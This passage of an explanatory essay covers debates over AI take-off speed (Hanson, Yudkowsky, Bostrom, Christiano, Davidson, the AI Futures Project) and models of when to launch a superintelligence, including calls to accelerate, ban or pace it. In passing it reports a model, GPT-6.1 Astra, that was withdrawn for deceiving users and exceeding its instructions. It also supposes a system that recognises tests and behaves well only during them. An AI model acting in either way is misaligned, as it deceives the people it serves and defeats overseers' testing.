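A soft take-off does not require returns to be as finely balanced as he suggested, and the starting pace matters at least as much as the balance. If the first doubling takes two years, a thousandfold increase takes 20 years when every doubling takes equally long and 15 when each is 7 per cent shorter than the last, and both are soft take-offs. If the first doubling takes one month, the same two cases take ten months and seven and a half months, and both are hard take-offs.

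In 2017 both men claimed that AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, supported their views. It learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this showed that one simple design had overtaken centuries of accumulated human play without trading parts with other systems. Hanson replied that a tool suited to one narrow class of problems provides little evidence about how many tools a general mind needs.

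Language models have since partly supported both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. One general method now produces programs that can write code, translate and prove theorems, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and had thought that copying human brains was the most likely route to machines that replace workers. But the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and needed huge investments in chips, so a few people with a brilliant idea and one computer could not have built them. Several companies also reached similar levels of capability at about the same time. The record so far favours Hanson on locality, the question they disagreed about most sharply.

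### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom, who had also taken part in the 1998 symposium, tried to turn the question into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for each further unit of improvement.

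Suppose human researchers supply 10 units of effort a year, the AI supplies one unit a year for each point of intelligence it has, and each new point takes 10 units. An AI with no points gains one in its first year or so. At 10 points, it does as much of the work as the humans and gains two points a year. Bostrom called this stage the crossover, because from then on the system's own efforts drive most of its improvement. The table shows how long it takes to go from 10 points to 100.

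| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time from 10 points to 100 |
|---|---|
| Rises in step with intelligence, from 10 to 100 | 73 years |
| Stays at 10 | 17 years |
| Falls as intelligence rises, from 10 to 1 | 6 years |
| Drops to 1 immediately | 20 months |

In the third case, the equation reaches infinity about eleven months after the AI passes 100 points. The fourth case resembles an overhang, where one discovery suddenly makes everything easier.

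Bostrom replaced hard and soft take-off with three speeds. A fast take-off takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. On that scale none of the four cases is fast. He thought a slow take-off improbable, partly because the AI would attract more people and money as it became impressive, which would raise optimization power just as the AI started to contribute.

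The formula is useful for sorting arguments, since anyone who predicts a slow take-off has to say whether they expect little effort or great difficulty. It doesn't help with forecasting, because nobody can measure recalcitrance except by seeing how much progress a given effort produced, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Hanson answered in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 blog post, that a single project would still have to out-innovate the rest of the world, and that Bostrom had not explained how it would. The formula has one project's intelligence on the left-hand side, so it assumes that a project can be considered apart from the economy around it.

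### Why a slow take-off can be fast

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined the terms in a way that could be tested with economic statistics. In *Takeoff speeds*, he called a take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the take-off is fast.

World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 per cent a year, six times as fast, and no country has ever kept that up for long without starting very poor or finding oil. If an economy doubled in eight years, then four, two and one, its output would grow sixteenfold in 15 years. This is a slow take-off in Christiano's sense, yet it would be the fastest economic change in history. A slow take-off is also different from a soft one,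 a term Vinge once used for a change lasting a century, several times longer than this sequence.

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be making money from it and using it for research. He thought a slow take-off would bring large effects sooner than a fast one, because the world would change before the most powerful systems existed.

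He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so the gap between them and humans could open suddenly once a few changes happened to make technology possible. AI companies deliberately work on useful abilities, so they should find the intermediate steps. This is a good reply as long as developers know which abilities matter. An important ability that nobody measures could still appear suddenly.

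A drawback of this definition is that it measures the speed of economic growth rather than of AI progress. Suppose a laboratory's AI went from human level to far beyond it in a week, but factories and regulators then held back its effects, so output took four years to double. Vinge would have called this a hard take-off, but it would be slow by Christiano's test. This scenario is roughly what More had predicted with his Surge. If a superintelligence killed everyone before output doubled, the test would give no result.

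Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at length about take-off speeds in 2021 and looked for something to bet on. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky was nearer the truth, but both men had thought the result unlikely. Because his forecast was only about twice Christiano's, the result should only roughly double the odds a neutral observer gives his general view. Hanson would also have expected two rival companies to reach this level in the same month.

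### Models built on computing power

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) replaced verbal arguments with a simulation. He measured take-off from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. The central idea is that more capable AI needs more "effective compute", computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

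The length of the take-off then depends on the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20 per cent of tasks and 100 per cent, and on how quickly developers cross that gap by spending more money, buying better chips and improving their software. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing it takes four years. As AI takes over more of the work on chips and software, effective compute grows faster and the take-off shortens. Davidson's middle estimate was about three years. He expected the further step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year, unless people chose to go slower.

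The model draws more on Hanson's long-run growth curves than on Vinge, although its conclusion is closer to the years-long take-off that Vinge hoped for. Its least certain input is the gap, because nobody knew in 2023 how much computing power it would take to do any given share of human work, and the simulation could not determine this.

Later researchers modelled AI research itself. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated what would happen if AI fully automated the search for better software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. Their median estimate is therefore between three and ten years of progress in less than one year, which is much slower than the take-off over weeks or hours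 that Yudkowsky described.

| Who | Sudden | Gradual | What they time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Perhaps under 100 hours | A century (by 1998), or years (2005) | The whole transition |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Weeks or hours | Years or decades | One AI's rise above everything else |
| Bostrom | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries | One system's rise from human level to superintelligence |
| Christiano | One-year doubling comes first | Four-year doubling comes first | World output |
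| Davidson | Under a year | Ten years or more | AI's share of cognitive tasks, from 20% to 100% |

Davidson did not use the words in the table's last row as labels. They mark the two ends of the range he took seriously.

### The moving dates of the AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to publish detailed forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the project's April 2025 scenario, in which AI agents would improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they would become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially, pass the human level around the middle of the year, and reach superintelligence by early 2028. In the terms used in 1998, this is a soft approach followed by a hard take-off.

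Since then the group has moved its dates in both directions:

- In December 2025 its new model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Kokotajlo noted that the group's own expectations had been later than 2027 even when it published the scenario.
- In the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records. This is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
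- In August the dates came slightly closer again.
- In November all the authors of the latest update came to expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such AIs alone than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

The method also changed. The first model extended the trend in the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew how long a task an AI would have to complete to count as an Automated Coder, and people disagreed about whether the trend was bending upwards. Their preferred method now starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from it, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extend that trend.

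Such forecasts are very sensitive to the doubling time. Suppose AI makes programmers twice as fast today and an Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast. The speedup minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. The Automated Coder arrives in 17 months if each doubling takes four months, and in almost three years if each takes eight. A doubling time estimated from a short, noisy record can easily be off by a factor of two.

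The largest reason for the change in November was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also expected the Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, which implies about a 50 per cent chance that the two would arrive less than a year apart. A gap that short would be close to a hard take-off, measured in months.

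Others who follow the same evidence are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent, and worried that people were treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. He also reported that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one that occurred only about a 4 per cent chance. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even most people who fear such outcomes expected the extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* includes the original AI 2027 scenario among the forecasts that real-world data contradict.

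The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked when AI would beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer, assuming this happens this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of prediction. The milestone is similar to the automation of all white-collar work, so these forecasts are about twenty years later than the earlier ones.

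Some of that gap comes from timing, because the panel answered months before METR's report. But the panel's dates do not show whether its members expect a soft take-off. The speed of the change is a separate question from its date, and surveys usually cover only the date. A forecaster might expect AI to lack a few human skills until 2050 and then gain them all within a month, or might expect automated research next year followed by a decade of gradual gains.

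### Which kind is under way

So far, progress in AI has looked like a soft take-off. Over more than six years, the public has watched language models go from writing plausible paragraphs to proving theorems. Several companies have stayed close to one another, and the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic achieved similar gains in METR's test of automated research. People disagree about when the take-off began, or whether it has, because AI is far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others. This disagreement fits Vinge's 2005 description of a soft take-off.

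This take-off has also come with plenty of warning. Researchers and newspapers have been arguing about its precursors for months, whereas Vinge's hard take-off would have no obvious precursors. Outsiders see the precursors late, however. Mowshowitz's earlier *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at publicly available models could attribute the whole change to one jump, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the companies' unreleased models makes a continuing acceleration harder to dismiss.

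A soft start is weak evidence that the rest of a take-off will be soft. In the sequence of eight-, four-, two- and one-year doublings, the first doubling takes more than half of the total time, and people living through it would see only rather fast growth. Christiano has become much more worried. In November 2026, when he was on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, he said there was a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months, Mother Jones reported. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so if it soon doubled in one year, that would be a fast take-off by his 2018 definition.

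Automated research could also change the answer on locality. Suppose two companies are six months apart, and each automates its research when it reaches the same level. If automation doubles the pace, the leader makes progress that would have taken a year at the old rate before its rival reaches that level. If automation makes progress ten times as fast, the leader makes five years' worth. A six-month lead, which hardly matters today, would then become a large gap in technology unless the rival could copy or steal what the leader had found.

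Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now speeds up progress to about 1.7 times the normal pace. At that rate, a six-month lead equals about ten months of progress at the normal pace, and the field would stay as crowded as Hanson expected. For Yudkowsky's scenario to happen, the factor would have to be much larger, and the leader would have to keep its methods secret while the factor rises.

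## Whether to hurry, to wait or to set the pace

A person can want a superintelligence and still want to wait for it. Waiting gives researchers more time to make it safe, but meanwhile people die of diseases it might have cured. More and Yudkowsky both counted those deaths against delay in 2000, but neither worked out how many deaths a given gain in safety would justify. Bostrom studied this trade-off in 2003 and again in 2026, and reached very different answers, mainly because he counted different people.

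### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom used an estimate from Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains that computers around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and he assumed that a human brain needs 10^17. The supercluster could then support about 10^38 human minds, so every century of delay in settling it loses about 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Even if only biological humans count, at ten billion to a star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

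Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he reckoned that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand into space, rather than the loss from expanding late.

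The conclusion assumes that creating a happy person is a benefit comparable to saving one. Many people reject this. On a "person-affecting" view, we owe something only to people who exist or will exist anyway, and nobody is harmed by never being born. Bostrom considered this view too. If no one alive today will live to see the stars settled, extinction would shorten each living person's life by about 40 years, which is terrible but on a similar scale to poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live that long, they have a reason to want the technology soon, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

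### If only people alive now count

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops this second view in detail. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, living people have an average of 40 years left. If it works, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

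(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure describes an average that few people would act on. It counts the thousandth extra year of life as much as the coming year. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his later models give less weight to years in the far future.

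His next model asks when to launch, assuming that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction each year. The best moment comes when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The table gives the waiting times from his formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
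|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| *Risk accepted at launch, after any wait* | *69%* | *19%* | *3.4%* | *1%* |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly or moderately. If it falls fast, a short wait is enough. If it hardly falls at all, waiting usually gains too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

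Other assumptions move the dates without changing the pattern. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people discount future years by 3 per cent a year. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch.

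Bostrom then separates the period before the system exists from the period between its completion and its full deployment. He assumes that safety improves at a moderate rate in the first period, while researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once they have the system itself, they can test it and use its help, so he expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The burst of progress is an assumption, however, and it would be smaller if the system could recognise tests and behave well only during them.

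The model's death rate is also too high for a short wait. Bostrom divides 1 by the 40 years that people have left, so 2.5 per cent of them, or about 200 million, die every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the population. This rate is lower because most people are young and most of their deaths are decades away. With the lower rate, and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch when the risk is about 6 per cent instead of 19. For a long wait, the true figure lies between the two, because the people now alive would grow older.

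In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote its calculations as support for hurrying, although they leave out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom, however, says that the paper implies no particular policy. In a note to the forum version, he adds that he set aside the analysis that counts future generations, and that anyone choosing a date would need to consider other important factors.

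### A break-even point

A smaller sum shows how much depends on who counts. Suppose that a superintelligence launched today would save everyone alive, except that it has a 10 per cent chance of killing them all. Waiting a year costs 0.75 per cent of them through ordinary deaths, but lowers the risk. Write p for the risk today, d for the share who die during the year, and Δ for the amount by which the risk falls. The expected share of living people saved is:

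- 1 − p if the launch is today
- (1 − d) × (1 − p + Δ) if it is a year from now

These are equal when Δ = d(1 − p)/(1 − d), which is 0.68 of a percentage point if the risk today is 10 per cent. Waiting is then worthwhile if a year of research would cut the risk to below about 9.3 per cent. If the risk today were 50 per cent, a cut of just over 0.38 of a point would be enough, because many of the people who died during the year would have died in the launch anyway.

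Now let all future generations together count for w times as much as everyone alive, and suppose that a year's delay costs them nothing. The break-even cut becomes:

Δ = d(1 − p) / (1 + w − d)

| Weight of future generations (w) | Cut in risk that justifies a year's wait | As a chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 of a percentage point | 1 in 150 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1 in 300 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 1 in 150,000 |

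*Astronomical Waste* gives future generations so much weight that the deaths of living people hardly affect whether a delay is worthwhile. A year's delay must still reduce existential risk at least slightly to be justified, because future generations would lose about a billionth of their time.

Other dangers raise the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay. If war or an engineered disease has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone during that year, research has to cut the risk from AI by about a further 0.09 of a percentage point. Giving future generations more weight does not lower this extra requirement, because they would lose everything in that catastrophe too. A delay of ten million years would therefore be a bad choice in practice. Even if the chance of such a catastrophe were one in a million each year, humanity would have only about one chance in 20,000 of surviving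 the delay.

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers just these two risks. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might then fail to make the world safer, because a selfish developer could respond by launching earlier.

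### Growth against extinction

In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones measures the benefits of AI partly in income. As Bostrom summarises the paper, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant chance each year of killing everyone. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

Suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing extinction. At the start, people value a year of life at six times a year's income, and this multiple rises as they get richer. The planner should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten, because the loss from a 1 per cent risk then equals the gain from 10 per cent growth.

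If each doubling of income adds as much to people's welfare as the last, that point comes after 40 years, and the planner accepts a total risk of 33 per cent. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, that point comes after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. Nobody can say with confidence which assumption better describes people many times richer than anyone today.

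Jones's planner tolerates far more risk if the AI also makes people live longer. Rich people value extra years of life more than extra income, so the benefit of longer life does not shrink with wealth in the way that the benefit of income does. This explains much of the difference between his cautious results and Bostrom's bold ones. A person should accept little risk if they expect AI to bring mainly wealth, but might accept a lot if they expect it to cure ageing.

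The planner in this model can only stop, because a pause does not make the AI safer. Tom Houlden has explored a version in which it does. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth might improve humanity's chances in the long run, even if it adds to the danger at first, because a society that gets rich sooner will also spend heavily on protecting itself sooner.

### Those who want to go faster

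The effective accelerationism movement spread among technologists on social media from 2022. Its members want people to build AI as fast as they can, and they trust markets and new technology to handle most of the dangers. Their best argument is the death toll from delay. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen described preventable deaths caused by slowing down AI as a form of murder. These deaths are the harm from waiting in the break-even sum. They are a good reason for speed if waiting would not make AI much safer, but accelerationists have to show that separately.

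David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has a different objection to slowing down. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's plan for AI legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's largest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks argued that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

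The charge is plausible, because established companies often do benefit from expensive rules. But the plan is aimed at frontier models, the most capable ones, and a small custom model would escape most of it if lawmakers drew the line well. A start-up that wanted to reach the frontier would still face the costs. Safety advocates also reply that small models can be dangerous, especially ones that anybody can download and alter. Whether Anthropic would profit from the rules has no bearing on how large the risk is, and rules that benefit the company that proposed them can also protect the public.

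### Those who want a ban

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. This is also a position on timing, but it sets conditions for going ahead, whereas other positions set a date.

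In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development, and forbid systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would make some of today's AI illegal. But a law meant to prevent a dangerous capability has to set its limit below that capability, and nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

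Yudkowsky, who once wanted a seed AI by 2005, now wants a worldwide ban that covers research on better algorithms as well as chips. He and Nate Soares think disaster is almost certain. According to Bostrom, even they seem to favour building a superintelligence eventually, after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to do it safely. Vinge's fourth route, improving the human brain, would then be preparation for his first, building a superintelligent computer.

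The case for a ban is good if the risk is very high and researchers do not yet know how to lower it. A launch cannot be undone, while a ban can end when the evidence improves. The main doubt is whether it would end, and whether it would work in the meantime. Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to go wrong:

- Work might continue in secret, in the military, or in the countries least willing to cooperate.
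- Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- Governments might build a system of control that outlasts its purpose.
- A brief moratorium might become permanent, because on each new launch date the people in charge would again prefer to wait a little longer.

He does not say how likely any of these is, and a careful agreement could guard against some of them. But a ban strict enough to prevent secret work is also the most likely to become permanent.

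The choice depends on whether the United States and China could agree. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an agreement is more plausible than people assume. Today governments have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but closer to the threshold they will only have to look at what existing systems can do. This works if progress is gradual, but a sudden jump would leave them little time to look.

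The AI Futures Project wants such an agreement now. Its July proposal, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040 and have the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *View* points out that present models could support years of innovation and growth if companies built more data centres, so a pause would not stop most people from benefiting from AI. It also compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put self-interest aside.

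If a superintelligence would otherwise come in 2027, about 800 million people would die during a wait until 2040, at the present death rate. For someone who counts only living people, the delay would be justified only if it cut a 50 per cent risk of disaster to below about 45 per cent, or removed a 10 per cent risk almost entirely. Waiting is therefore hard to defend unless one thinks that disaster is likely or cares about future generations.

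### Those who want to set the pace

A third group wants AI to keep advancing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central claim, quoted by Reece (2026), is that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. The letter asks governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this request should be uncontroversial, because companies and governments that have not prepared will be unable to coordinate when they need to.

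Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that governments should prepare but are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, because governments might regulate badly. They would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. If the industry passed that point, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want better technology for checking that rivals keep an agreement, which would be useful whether or not anyone slows down.

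Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. During a two-year delay, 1.5 per cent of living people would die. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, the delay has to cut it by only 1.4 points to be worthwhile, so a great reduction would easily justify it. Amodei also called current models a gold mine of insight into how to build AI well. This resembles Bostrom's burst of safety progress, except that Amodei thinks it is already available.

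The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, but governments did not. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied, "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones. This would slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next.

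Amodei still opposes a pause. He thinks it is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because people can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, could find no explanation for Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely, or for his confidence that Anthropic would notice if that belief were wrong. Mowshowitz also wanted to know whether Amodei would support a pause that every country joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei's objection is about China.

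Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Research would resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Bostrom's models suggest that pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help most. The two sides disagree mainly about how close that moment is. Paul Christiano thinks it has come and, according to Mowshowitz, wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

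OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as well as how fast AI advances. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports on their essay, published hours after Amodei's, in which they argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A limit on capability would need a way to measure the gap between AI and people, and it would have to bind every developer.

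### Six weeks, or three days

Anthropic has begun to slow down unilaterally. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continues its research during that time with help from its existing models, so it loses much less than six weeks of progress.

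Waiting periods do better because they apply again each time a model improves. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The project estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the take-off, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

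A single developer therefore cannot give the world much time. Those six weeks would be a large sacrifice for a developer in a close race, but they would barely delay the technology. Bostrom calls this kind of pause burning a lead. It avoids many of the dangers of government control, but it lasts only until a competitor catches up, and he puts current leads at a small number of months. One company's restraint could not provide Amodei's extra year or two, let alone the many years Lifland wants.

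The delay may still be worthwhile, because waiting a few days also does little harm. By the break-even calculation, delaying a superintelligence by two and a half days is justified if it cuts a 10 per cent risk by about one part in 20,000. Six weeks of work on security could plausibly do that, for example by making the model harder to steal. The benefit would then come almost entirely from the work rather than the later date.

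One company's restraint can also make it easier for others to hold back. In the autumn OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users and exceeded its instructions more often than its predecessor. Mowshowitz argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that this allowed Anthropic, which was then ahead, to hold back its next models without losing its lead. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

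But each company can abandon a voluntary step when a rival pulls ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all. He observes that Amodei was very worried about AI but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, and that inspectors can restrain banks only because the government can punish the banks. Amodei agrees that only a law can make every company comply. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to pass one. VandeHei and Allen note that there was still no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.
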